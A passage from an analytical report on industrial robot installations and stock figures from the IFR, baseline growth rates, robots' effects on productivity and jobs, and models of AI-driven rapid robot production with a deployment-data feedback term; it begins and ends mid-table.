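| 2021 | 526,000 | +35% | 275,000 | 251,000 |
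| 2022 | 553,000 | +5% | 290,000 | 263,000 |
| 2023 | 541,000 | −2% | 276,000 | 265,000 |
| 2024 | 542,000 | 0% | 295,000 | 247,000 |
| 2025 | 603,000 | +11% | 354,000 | 249,000 |

Three years (2016, 2017 and 2021) account for four fifths of the increase since 2015. An average growth rate therefore depends heavily on whether its first and last years fall before or after one of these jumps.

### Choosing the years

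| Period | Average yearly growth in installations |
|---|---|
| 2009–2025 | 15.5% |
| 2013–2018 | 19% |
| 2015–2025 | 9.0% |
| 2018–2025 | 5.2% |
| 2020–2025 | 9.1% |
| 2022–2025 | 2.9% |
| 2025 alone | 11% |

The growth rate in the first row is high because it starts in the financial crisis, when installations fell to 60,000, according to IFR's *Worldwide distribution of industrial robots* (2019). They had averaged about 115,000 a year from 2005 to 2008. Measured from that average, growth to 2025 is 9.4% a year, close to the ten-year figure. So 9% is a plausible estimate of the long-run rate, but the market has grown more slowly since 2018, and much more slowly since 2022.

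One way to depend less on the end points is to fit a trend line through the logarithms of all eleven figures:

ln *I*ₜ = *a* + *bt*

Here *I*ₜ is installations in year *t*, and the slope *b* gives a yearly growth rate of e^*b* − 1. For 2015 to 2025 the slope is 0.076, or 7.9% a year. The usual 95% range for the growth rate is 5.4% to 10.5%. This is too narrow, because the formula assumes that each year's deviation from the trend is independent of the last, while in practice good and bad years come in runs.

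A single year's growth rate is the worst choice of baseline, partly because the IFR may still revise it. IFR's *What's Next in Automation* (2026), a June presentation, put installations in 2025 at 621,000, up 15%. Three months later the figure was 603,000, up 11%. Growth for 2021 was revised upward, from the 31% that Müller (2022) reported in *World Robotics 2022* to 35% in the later figures in the table.

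### China and everyone else

The country figures for 2025 come from IFR, and the last column compares them with the 2015 figures in the 2019 edition.

| | Installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Average yearly growth since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | +18% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | +3% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 0% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | −2% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | +2% |
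| India | almost 10,500 | +15% | +18% |
| Other and unspecified | about 109,000 | +7% | +6% |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | +9% |

China installed 59,000 more robots in 2025 than in 2024, and the whole world installed 61,000 more. Outside China, installations rose by less than 1%, from 247,000 to 249,000. They were 244,000 in 2017, so the market outside China has hardly grown in eight years, although it rose and fell in between.

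The 11% global rate is a weighted average of one large market that grew by 20% and a mixed group of others that together did not grow, so it doesn't describe any actual market. India is growing as fast as China has, but from such a low level that it adds little to the global total. If India kept up its 27% average annual growth since 2020, it would install about 27,000 robots in 2029, an increase equal to 3% of today's world total.

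China's growing share also changes the average growth rate over time. Suppose Chinese installations grow by 10% a year and the rest of the world stays flat. World growth would be 5.9% in 2026 and 7.7% in 2035. It would rise every year, even though no country's growth was speeding up, because China would make up more of the total. A model with one world growth rate can't reproduce this, so it is better to give China its own rate.

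### What has driven demand

Much of the unevenness comes from the car and electronics industries. Between 2013 and 2018, installations grew by 13% a year in the car industry and 24% in electronics, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019). In 2018 demand for electronic devices weakened, and the electronics industry bought 14% fewer robots. Sales of consumer electronics rose sharply during the pandemic, and manufacturers added capacity. By 2023 many were running down their inventories, and the industry's robot purchases fell by 20%, as Müller and colleagues report.

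Over a longer period these swings cancel out. The two industries together bought about 245,000 robots in 2017 and 255,000 in 2024, an increase of 4%, while the world total rose by 36%. Most of the growth came from other industries, especially makers of metal products and machinery, whose installations grew by 12% a year from 2019 to 2024.

In 2025 the car industry contributed to growth again, but mainly in China. Popa reports that Chinese car makers installed 78,900 robots, up 38%, and China's metal and machinery industry installed 78,700, up 44%. Those rates imply that the two industries installed about 46,000 more robots than the year before, which is three quarters of the worldwide increase. Two industries in one country can't be expected to repeat that every year. Chinese food companies, for instance, installed 86% more robots in 2024 and 37% fewer in 2025.

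Government policy is another driver. Jane Heffner, the IFR's president, credits China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, and Chinese installations have grown fivefold since 2015. But car and electronics makers were also expanding in China over that period, so the totals don't show how much of the growth came from the strategy and how much from ordinary investment. Policy hasn't prevented downturns either. In his foreword to the 2024 edition by Müller and colleagues, Michael Scheuter, who chairs the IFR's committee of industrial robot suppliers, calls the fall in 2023 China's first since 2009, but the IFR's own series also has falls in 2018 and 2019. Government support is set to continue. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 that puts robotics at the centre of industrial policy.

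The effect of a subsidy is easier to see in Britain, where companies could deduct more than the cost of new equipment from their taxable profits until early 2023. Robot installations reached a record 3,800 in 2023 and fell by 35% in 2024, according to The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025). The tax break seems to have brought purchases forward more than it raised their long-run level.

Rising wages and ageing populations make robots more attractive, and the IFR expects both to support demand for years. Both change slowly, so they are a reasonable basis for a long-run trend but do little to explain a 35% jump in one year. They are also not enough by themselves to produce strong growth. Japan and South Korea have rapidly ageing populations, but between 2015 and 2025 yearly installations rose by only 3% in Japan and fell by about a fifth in South Korea.

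Robots have also become cheaper. Installations in 2018 were worth $16.5 billion, or about $39,000 per robot. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* puts the market at a record $16.7 billion. If that refers to 2024, the latest full year available at the time, the average price fell to about $31,000. Annual spending on robot arms would then have grown by only 1% in six years, before inflation, while the number installed per year grew by 28%. The baseline growth rate should therefore be much lower in a model that measures robots in dollars than in one that uses unit counts.

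Better software may already account for some of the past growth. The IFR lists advances in AI and machine vision, as well as easier programming, among its reasons to expect more demand. A modeller who treats an IFR forecast as the growth path without a deployment-data flywheel, then adds the full effect of AI, may count part of that effect twice.

### The IFR's forecasts and their record

The IFR expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026, 9% more than in 2025, and 806,000 in 2029. This is an average growth rate of 7.5% a year from 2025 to 2029. The table compares forecasts from five earlier editions with the latest figures. The forecast from the 2023 edition is in Müller (2023), in *World Robotics 2023*.

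| Edition | Year forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2019 | 420,870 | 387,000 | −8% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 583,520 | 553,000 | −5% |
| 2022 | 2022 | almost 570,000 | 553,000 | −3% |
| 2022 | 2023 | 600,000 | 541,000 | −10% |
| 2022 | 2025 | almost 700,000 | 603,000 | −14% |
| 2023 | 2023 | over 590,000 | 541,000 | −8% |
| 2023 | 2024 | 600,000 | 542,000 | −10% |
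| 2024 | 2024 | 541,000 | 542,000 | 0% |
| 2024 | 2025 | 555,000 | 603,000 | +9% |
| 2025 | 2025 | 575,000 | 603,000 | +5% |

The forecasts tend to follow the recent past. They were too high after the booms of 2013–2018 and 2021, and too low after two flat years. The 2024 edition expected annual installations to reach 602,000 in 2027, but they passed that level two years early.

For the year in progress, the IFR's five forecasts missed by an average of 4.9%. Assuming that installations would stay at the previous year's level would have produced an average error of 5.4%. The forecasts contain some information beyond the previous year's level, but not much.

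The 2025 forecast was too low almost entirely because of China. Müller had considered growth of around 10% achievable there, which would have meant about 325,000 robots. The actual figure was 29,000 higher. The world total exceeded its forecast by 28,000, so errors elsewhere roughly cancelled out.

The forecast for 2029 extends four years beyond the latest data. Only two older forecasts in the table extend as far, and both were too high: installations were 5% below the forecast for 2022 and 14% below the one for 2025. If the new forecast misses by the same percentages, installations in 2029 will be between 690,000 and 760,000, and growth will be between 3.6% and 6.1% a year. Two cases are little evidence for a correction, but the new forecast, like those two, follows a year of rapid growth.

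Splitting the forecast by region gives another reason for caution. If installations in China grow by 5 to 10% a year, as the IFR expects, they will reach 430,000 to 518,000 in 2029. For the world total to reach 806,000, other countries would then have to install 288,000 to 376,000, which means growth of 4 to 11% a year after eight years with almost none. That could happen, since South Korean car makers have investments due in 2027 and 2028 and the IFR sees the United States and India as strong markets. But if installations outside China stay flat, the world total will reach only 680,000 to 770,000, almost the same range as the correction for past errors gives.

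### The stock to 2029

The IFR's forecast of installations also determines its future stock figures, since the twelve-year rule fixes when each robot drops out of the stock. The calculation below starts from the 5.09 million robots at the end of 2025. For each following year, it adds the forecast installations and subtracts those from twelve years earlier (2014 to 2017). The IFR release gives no figures for 2027 and 2028, so the table uses an assumed constant growth rate of 7.2% a year between the two forecasts.

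| Year | Installed | Withdrawn | Stock at year-end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 603,000 | 178,000 | 5.09 million | 9.1% |
| 2026 | 655,000 | 221,000 | 5.52 million | 8.5% |
| 2027 | 702,000 | 254,000 | 5.97 million | 8.1% |
| 2028 | 752,000 | 304,000 | 6.42 million | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 806,000 | 400,000 | 6.83 million | 6.3% |

Installations rise by a third over these four years, but withdrawals more than double, so the stock's growth falls from 9% to a little over 6%. For the stock to keep growing by 9% a year, factories would have to install about 990,000 robots in 2029, nearly a quarter more than the IFR expects. If installations grew by only 4% a year, the stock's growth would fall to 4.9% by 2029.

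### Is the market approaching a ceiling?

A trend line on logarithms assumes that growth continues at the same percentage rate forever, whereas an S-shaped curve levels off. The most common version, the logistic curve, is

*I*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

where *K* is the maximum number of installations a year. Far below the ceiling the curve is almost exponential. Its continuous growth rate is *b*(1 − *I*/*K*), so growth has halved by the time installations reach half of *K*.

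The next table shows this curve fitted to the figures for 2013 to 2025 with three different ceilings and with none. The typical miss is the root mean square of the yearly percentage errors. The last column shows the present stock projected forward under the twelve-year rule.

| Ceiling on yearly installations | Typical miss | Installations in 2035 | Stock in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 8% | 690,000 | 7.7 million |
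| 1 million | 10% | 900,000 | 9.2 million |
| 2 million | 11% | 1.24 million | 10.9 million |
| None | 12% | 1.73 million | 12.8 million |

The curve with the lowest ceiling fits best because growth was faster before 2018 than after. But its advantage depends largely on two early years, 2013 and 2014. Without them, the gap between it and the curve with no ceiling shrinks from about four percentage points to less than two, which is small given that single years are often 10% or more off any smooth curve.

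The market has also appeared to reach a ceiling before. Installations stayed close to 400,000 a year from 2017 to 2020, and an analyst fitting an S-curve in 2020 would probably have put the maximum not far above that level. In 2021 factories installed 526,000 robots. Installations then stayed near 540,000 a year for three years, which looked like another ceiling until 2025.

The fitted curve with a ceiling of 700,000 implies that installations will now grow by about 3% a year, while the curve with no ceiling implies about 10%. Actual annual growth since 2015 has ranged from −9% to +35%, so it could take several more years of data to tell which curve is closer. The ceiling can also move as wages, robot prices and software change, so a *K* fitted to sales of past robots shouldn't set the limit in a model of much better robots.

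### A recommended baseline

The decade's average of 9% gives a lot of weight to the jump in 2016 and 2017, and the 3% rate since 2022 is measured from a peak. Most of the other estimates lie between them: 3 to 6% if only China grows, 4 to 6% from the IFR's forecast corrected for past errors, 7.5% from the uncorrected forecast, and 8% from the trend line. A reasonable baseline is growth in installations of 4 to 8% a year, with 6% as the central value. The limits are a judgement, and the data would not rule out a somewhat wider range.

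| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in installations | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Installations in 2035 | 890,000 | 1.08 million | 1.30 million |
| Stock in 2035 | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 10.5 million |
| Average growth of the stock | 5.4% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Doubling time of the stock | 13 years | 11 years | 9.5 years |

The stock figures use the twelve-year rule, so they will be comparable with the IFR's future figures if the IFR keeps its method. A model with a single growth rate for the stock should use 6.5%. A model that tracks robots by year of installation can use the installation path directly, and its stock will then grow by about 8% in 2026 and 6% in 2029.

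For a model with two regions, growth of 5 to 10% in China and 0 to 3% elsewhere gives a similar world range, from 3.2% to 7.6% a year until 2035. The Chinese rates extend the IFR's expectation by six years, and growth in the rest of the world averaged 3% a year from 2015 to 2025. Any model is also worth running with installation growth of 3% and 10%, which would give 8.2 million and 11.7 million robots in 2035.

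The central baseline is 6.5% a year, slower than the 9% used earlier for the spread of robots to other countries. At 6.5%, the world would need about 18 years to reach Germany's present robot density, instead of 13. Using the stock's average growth over the past ten years, which was 12%, would cause a larger error than using 9%. It would put 15.8 million robots in factories by 2035 and make a return to the boom of the 2010s the baseline.

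## Putting the figures into a growth model

A growth model has to explain why the stock of robots changes. Dividing the bookkeeping equation for the stock by its level at the start of the year splits its growth into two parts:

growth of the stock = installation ratio − retirement rate

The installation ratio is a year's installations divided by the stock at the start of that year. The retirement rate is withdrawals divided by the same stock. For 2025 this gives

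603,000 / 4,663,773 − 178,132 / 4,663,773 = 12.9% − 3.8% = 9.1%

For every 100 robots in use at the start of 2025, factories added 13 and the IFR wrote off 4.

The installation ratio used to be higher. The stock grew by an average of 12% a year over the past decade, which implies about 1.64 million robots at the end of 2015 and a ratio of roughly 19% in 2016. Annual installations have doubled since then, but the stock has grown faster. If the IFR forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029 is right, the ratio will still be close to 13% that year, while the retirement rate will have risen to 6%.

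To double the stock within 2026, factories would have to add 5.09 million robots and replace the 221,000 that the twelve-year rule removes. The total of 5.31 million installations would be about nine times the 2025 figure and would put the ratio at 104%. Doubling the stock by the end of 2030 would take an average of 1.34 million installations a year, a little over twice the 2025 figure.

### From robots to capital

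Most economic models measure machines in money. If the International Federation of Robotics' market value of $16.7 billion refers to 2024, the average robot cost about $31,000. The robot is only a third of the cost of a working system, so a system comes to about $92,000. At that price, factories spend about $50 billion a year on robot systems, and replacing the whole stock would cost about $470 billion.

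Since the arm makes up only a third of the system's cost, halving its price would cut the total by a sixth if nothing else changed. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, use a similar share and explain that the rest goes to local, specialised integrators who install, program and maintain the equipment. A modeller who applies the falling price of arms to the whole system assumes that integration gets cheaper just as quickly. Better software might make that happen by reducing the programming work, but arm prices alone aren't enough to tell whether it has.

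Unadjusted prices also don't account for changes in quality. The IFR published a price index for 1990 to 2005 that tried to correct for this, and the longer version of the survey by Jurkat and colleagues explains the method. Five multinational manufacturers each reported the list price, payload, accuracy, speed and reach of two robot models. Statisticians then estimated what a robot with the features of a 2005 model would have cost in earlier years. Between 1990 and 2005, prices fell by 40 to 60% before the correction, depending on the country, and by more than 75% after it, or about 9% a year. The IFR later stopped producing the index because of the effort involved and the IFR's confidentiality rules.

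The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of baseline. Suppose the number of robots installed grows by 9% a year. Average prices fell by almost 4% a year between 2018 and 2024, and if they kept falling at that pace, spending would grow by 5% a year. If quality-adjusted prices were still falling by 9% a year, purchases of quality-adjusted robot capital would grow by 15% a year with the same spending. The 15% figure assumes a price trend that ended two decades ago, so it is only an illustration. It is easy to count quality improvements twice by using quality-adjusted capital and then adding a separate term for better robots.

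### What a robot count leaves out

Each robot counts as one unit regardless of size, so the average price depends on the mix of models sold. Jurkat and colleagues note that many of the robots sold in recent years are small, so some of the fall in the average price from $39,000 to $31,000 may come from a shift toward smaller robots.

The IFR also doesn't publish how many hours robots run. A robot that works a single shift five days a week runs for about 2,100 hours a year, and one that never stops runs for 8,760, so a factory could quadruple the work its robots do without buying more. Operating hours matter for a deployment-data flywheel because the amount of data depends on them.

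The range of tasks a robot can do is harder still to express as a number. Welding arms can't do a cook's work, however many there are or however long they run. A model that adds robots to the human workforce therefore needs to specify which jobs they can do, and extra robots should add little output once those jobs are filled. A general-purpose robot would be able to do more kinds of jobs, so one could be worth more to the economy than several conventional arms of the same price.

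### What past robots did to productivity and jobs

Two well-known studies used IFR counts to estimate the effects of robots, and a modeller might be tempted to borrow their results. In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) studied productivity in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They matched the IFR's robot figures with economic data for 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing, as they explain in *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*.

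Robot use and productivity can rise together even when robots aren't the cause, so Graetz and Michaels used instruments, which are variables meant to predict robot adoption without affecting productivity in any other way. Their instruments were based on how much of an industry's work consists of tasks that suit robots. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour (0.37 in the accepted manuscript) and lowered the prices of the industries' products. They found no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

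Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024) challenged these results in *Robots at Work?*. Much of the original effect came from comparing industries that use many robots with industries that use hardly any, and the two groups differ in many other ways. When they kept only manufacturing and mining, the effect on labour productivity halved and the effect on prices was no longer significant. An earlier version of *Robots at Work?* also reported no effects for 2008 to 2015 and a flaw in one of the instruments.

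Acemoglu and Restrepo asked what robots did to jobs and wages in American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They had no count of robots in each zone, so they calculated its exposure:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of local employment × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose car makers add 50 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A zone with 20% of its workers in car making has an exposure of 10, and a zone with 2% has an exposure of 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the robot figures from European countries that had adopted robots earlier, to exclude causes specific to the United States.

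Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone without exposure. This amounts to about six jobs lost per robot. The national effect is smaller because other areas gain from cheaper goods and from profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 0.2 points for employment, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42% for wages. The abstract of their 2017 version gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points and 0.25 to 0.5%.

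They checked that the exposed zones had not already been declining between 1970 and 1990, and that the car industry alone didn't produce the result. They also acknowledge that the method would fail if some other shock had hit the same industries in Europe and America. The exposure measure assigns robots to places by industry, but the American plant survey found areas with far more robots than their industries would predict. *Robots and employment evidence from Italy* (2020) reports that a study of Germany with a similar approach reached contrasting results, so a model can't use the same number of jobs lost per robot everywhere.

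Applying these estimates to a boom would mean extrapolating far beyond their data. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the robot stock in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, or grew by about 10% a year. If growth of that size added 0.36 points to productivity growth, a stock that doubled every year would add only about 2.5 points, or half that using the corrected estimate. This calculation assumes that robots still do only the few tasks they did in the 1990s. The job estimates, by contrast, imply implausibly large effects. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the employment ratio by 0.2 points, 300 robots per thousand would lower it by 60 points, roughly all American employment.

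General-purpose robots would also change how automation affects demand for workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots displace workers from some tasks but also make production cheaper, which raises demand for people in the tasks that robots can't do. The balance between the two effects depends on how many such tasks remain, and robots that could do most physical work would leave fewer. They would also spread through many industries at once, leaving economists few unaffected places to use for comparison.

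### How models of rapid growth choose their robot figures

Models of AI-driven expansion mostly start from production rather than these estimates. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) take the present pace from IFR data, which show that the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. They then consider how fast robots could multiply if AI-directed machines did all the physical work, including making more robots. They tentatively estimate a doubling time of about a year with present physical technology, although the appendix also gives "a few years".

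They expect the pace to increase because experience makes production cheaper. If robots become twice as easy to make, a self-reproducing fleet can grow twice as fast. They found estimates that production becomes twice as easy after 1 to 10 doublings of cumulative output in the chemical industry, 1 to 2.5 in hardware and about 3 in the whole economy, and settled on 1 to 5 for robots. They admit that no trustworthy experience curve exists for robots, which is the main weakness of the estimate.

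The assumption has dramatic consequences. If the growth rate doubles after every *k* doublings of the stock, then

growth rate = *g*₀ × (*S* / *S*₀)^(1/*k*)

where *g*₀ and *S*₀ are the starting growth rate and stock. The stock in this equation becomes infinite after *k*/*g*₀ years. Starting from a one-year doubling time (*g*₀ = 0.69), that takes 1.4 years if *k* is 1, 4.3 years if it is 3 and 7.2 years if it is 5. Physical limits would intervene first, and Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times might bottom out at days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion* objected that engineers might beat biology, so the analogy can't set a maximum speed.

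The IFR's stock figures don't follow this equation. The stock has roughly tripled in ten years, which is 1.6 doublings. With *k* = 3, its growth rate should have risen by almost half, but growth in 2025 was below the decade's average. Past robot counts therefore can't supply a value for *k*. They don't refute the argument, though, because today's robots don't reproduce themselves and customers' demand limits their number.

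*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) finds a similar speed with a different method. It combines American input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with data on the equipment each industry holds. If machines replace all labour and the economy reinvests all its output, that output can double about once a year. The doubling time rises to somewhat under two years with construction delays, or to 20 months if the economy reinvests only half its output.

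Binder starts with almost no autonomous robots, so his model doesn't use the stock of 5 million industrial robots. In his simulation of the transition, robot production reaches roughly tens of millions a year within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double. To the objection that some work will be hard to automate, he replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could support a twentyfold expansion.

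His estimate of the return on a robot is less secure. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. If installation and programming tripled the cost, as they do for industrial arms, it would take 18 weeks. That is still very quick, so the result depends much more on whether the robot can do the job than on these added costs. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected more broadly on the Effective Altruism Forum that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

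Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from sales of perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year at $100,000 each and assumes that every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, a middle value from other industries. Ten doublings would bring the price down to about $10,000. The starting price already looks high, since AgiBot's revenue per robot in 2025 was about $30,000.

Todd uses car factories to estimate how fast robot production could expand. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms. If half of that capacity by weight went into 80-kilogram robots, factories could make nearly a billion robots a year, and he thinks they might reach that rate in under five years. Production would have to double about every three and a half months to do so. If it doubled every year, reaching that rate would take 17 years.

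One commenter replied that Todd was wrong to compare robots with cars. Robots need many small, precise joints and careful calibration, so the commenter thought making them may be more like making surgical robots, and expected the expansion to take 20 years. In a separate discussion, under *How quickly could robots scale up*, a reader guessed that superintelligent AI could reach a billion robots a year in about one year. Neither had a production study to support their estimate.

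*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that makers produced 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but from a base that Denain and Rivière call "anomalous", with most buyers wanting the robots for research or marketing. They give arms a doubling time of about eight years for 2022 to 2025. Installations counted by the IFR grew by only 2.9% a year over that period, a doubling time of 24 years, so the eight-year figure shouldn't be treated as an IFR trend.

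Denain and Rivière then examine what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current reducer output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. They conclude that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They leave out robots that build robots and the effect of deployment data, so their estimate describes the period before those feedbacks would matter.

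Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), contains no robots. It links investment in AI to economic growth through "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute rises past a threshold, AI can do a growing share of tasks, and eventually all of them. The model does not distinguish between manual and mental tasks. *GATE* explains that good measurements were lacking for the value of physical work and for the main parameters of robotics. It also leaves out data as a separate input, and warns that data may be especially costly to gather for physical tasks. The model could therefore automate a warehouse as soon as there was enough effective compute, before anyone had built the robots.

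| Model | Starting figure | Doubling time | Source of the speed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | All robots, which last doubled in 6 years | About 1 year, then shorter | Estimates for self-reproducing robots; other industries' experience curves | No reliable curve for robots |
| Binder | Almost no autonomous robots | 1 to 2 years | American input–output tables | Shows what is possible, not what is likely |
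| Todd | 10,000 humanoids a year | 3.5 months, or 1 year without car plants | Weight of cars produced | Precision parts are harder to make |
| Denain and Rivière | 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 arms a year | 6 months and 8 years | Production trends since 2022 | Small humanoid base; no feedback |
| *GATE* | None | None for robots | Growth of computing power | Treats physical and mental work alike |

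The starting figure matters less in models with faster growth. A twofold error in it shifts the path by one doubling time, which is eight years at the industrial stock's present growth but one year in Binder's economy. Almost everything else about the path depends on the assumptions about production and capability.

### A minimal model with feedback

A small model makes it possible to see what a flywheel would add. Let *R* be the stock, *I* installations, *H* the total hours that robots have ever worked and *A* their capability. Each year:

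*H*ₜ = *H*ₜ₋₁ + *h* × (*R*ₜ₋₁ + *R*ₜ) / 2

*A*ₜ = *H*ₜ^*φ*

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *g*) × *A*ₜ₋₁ / *A*ₜ₋₂

*R*ₜ = *R*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ − *I*ₜ₋₁₂

Here *h* is the number of hours a robot works in a year, *g* is the growth in installations from all other causes, and *φ* is the strength of the feedback. Experience has no effect when *φ* = 0, and doubling the total hours raises installations by 41% when *φ* = 0.5. That increase would happen if each doubling cut the cost of a robot system by 20% and each 1% cut in cost raised sales by about 1.55%. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, chosen to make the effect large enough to notice.

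The model starts from the 5.09 million robots and 603,000 installations of 2025. A stock that had always grown by 9% a year would have accumulated about 59 million robot-years of work by then. If *h* stays constant, it cancels out.

The table shows four versions. The first is the central baseline of 6% growth in installations. The second adds feedback to that baseline. The third assumes that feedback has always operated and already explains part of the 6%. Total hours are now growing by 9% a year, which raises installations by 4.4% when *φ* is 0.5 and leaves 1.5% for *g*. The fourth is the same as the third until 2025, when 1% of robot-hours produce useful training data, and only those hours count towards capability. From 2026, 20% of new robots return data.

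| | Stock in 2030 | Stock in 2035 | Growth of installations in 2030 | Growth of installations in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, *g* = 6% | 7.1 million | 9.5 million | 6% | 6% |
| Feedback added, *g* = 6% | 7.6 million | 12.1 million | 11% | 11% |
| Feedback already in the baseline, *g* = 1.5% | 7.1 million | 9.4 million | 6% | 5% |
| As above, but more new robots return data | 7.9 million | 16.2 million | 21% | 17% |

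Adding feedback to the baseline produces 2.5 million more robots by 2035, but this probably counts some of the effect twice, because feedback that has always had the same strength is already part of the trend. Once the modeller accounts for the feedback in past growth, the path is almost the same as without feedback.

Growth speeds up in the fourth version because the share of robots that return data rises. While that share is constant, it cancels out of the model, just as *h* does. When it jumps, the new robots quickly produce more data than all the earlier ones, and installations grow by as much as 21% a year. The effect then fades because the total amount of data becomes harder to double as it grows.

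The result is very sensitive to the starting share, for which there are no published figures. If 5% of past robot-hours had produced useful data, the stock in 2035 would be 10.7 million. If only 0.1% had, it would be 57 million, and factories would have to install 14 million robots that year. The model has no limits on factories or parts, so the shortage of reducers and the time needed to build plants would probably stop such a boom much earlier. It also assumes that data never stops being useful, whereas the library robot's accuracy improved little after the first hour and a half.

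The strength of the feedback also determines whether growth can keep accelerating. If installations, the stock and total hours all grow at the same rate *x*, then approximately

*x* = *g* + *φx*, so *x* = *g* / (1 − *φ*)

With *g* at 3%, the steady rate is 6% when *φ* is 0.5 and 30% when it is 0.9. As long as *φ* is below 1, feedback raises the growth rate, but the rate eventually levels off. If *φ* is 1 or more, growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it.

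### Why history can't supply the feedback term

The same formula explains why fitting the model to past data doesn't work. Suppose the steady growth rate has been 9%. That fits *g* = 9% with no feedback, *g* = 4.5% with *φ* = 0.5, and *g* = 0.9% with *φ* = 0.9. All three fit the past equally well, but they imply different effects if a subsidy or a new kind of robot raises *g* by one percentage point. Growth would eventually rise by one point in the first case, two in the second and ten in the third.

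The year-to-year swings in the data don't help much in estimating *φ*. Total robot-hours build up smoothly, so in a statistical fit they behave almost like a time trend. The sudden jumps in installations came from investment by electronics and car makers, and a sum of all past robot-hours can't explain a 35% rise in one year. Causation also runs in both directions, because more installations lead to more hours whether or not the hours improve anything. Finally, experience in making robots lowers their cost, and total production rises along with total hours, so a positive estimate of *φ* might only measure progress in the robot makers' own factories.

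A more basic problem is that most robots in the IFR's stock don't learn from their work. Binder notes that engineers had to program every motion of industrial arms in advance because the arms could neither see nor think. Over twelve years, such an arm adds tens of thousands of hours to *H* but almost no useful training data. Even a perfect estimate of *φ* from these arms wouldn't apply to robots that do learn. Humanoids and other learning robots have been sold for only a few years, and many of those sales were for research and data collection.

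Comparing countries wouldn't solve the problem either. A maker can send software trained on data from Chinese factories to customers in Germany the same day, so countries with few robots may benefit as much as those with many. Comparing makers is more promising, because companies tend to keep their data to themselves. A modeller would need each maker's robot-hours, the share of those hours that produced training data, a separate measure of what the robots can do, and later sales. The IFR collects sales from each maker but publishes only totals, and it doesn't ask for the other figures.

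Until such data exist, modellers should vary *φ* across scenarios, lowering *g* to match whenever they raise *φ*. A reasonable range is from 0 to just above 1, because the model's behaviour changes at 1 and the robot counts don't rule out values on either side.

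## Detecting a shift to self-reinforcing growth

Robots would be speeding up their own spread only if the fleet's percentage growth rate rose as the fleet got larger, and data from working robots caused the rise. Fast growth alone shows neither. If a maker sells 100 robots one year, 400 the next and 1,600 the year after, its sales grow quickly, but at the same 300% rate both times. Many successful products grow like this while the numbers are small.

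Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for a similar shift in the whole economy by testing whether computing and AI were about to make growth accelerate sharply. He also checked for other changes that such a shift should bring. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth should be rising and the share of income that goes to owners of capital should be approaching 100%. Productivity growth was slowing, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The same approach suits robots, because a deployment-data flywheel should change more than the number of robots sold.

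### The acceleration test

A simple equation tests whether growth speeds up with the size of the fleet:

*g* = *a* + *b* · ln(stock)

Here *g* is the stock's growth during a year and ln(stock) is the logarithm of the stock at the start of that year. If *b* is zero, growth is steadily exponential. If *b* is negative, growth slows as the fleet gets larger, and if *b* is positive, growth accelerates. Since ln(stock) rises by roughly *g* each year, the equation also gives the pace of any acceleration:

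yearly change in *g* ≈ *b* × *g*

With *b* at 0.1, growth of 10% this year becomes 11% next year and about 20% after seven years.

JARA republishes the IFR's stock estimates every autumn. The table's figures for 2017 come from *Operational stock 2020* (2021), those for 2018 to 2020 from *Operational stock 2021* (2022), and those for 2021 to 2024 from JARA's table for 2024. The growth rate for 2025 was calculated earlier with the twelve-year rule.

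| Year | Stock at the start | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.84 million | 15.7% |
| 2018 | 2.13 million | 14.8% |
| 2019 | 2.44 million | 12.3% |
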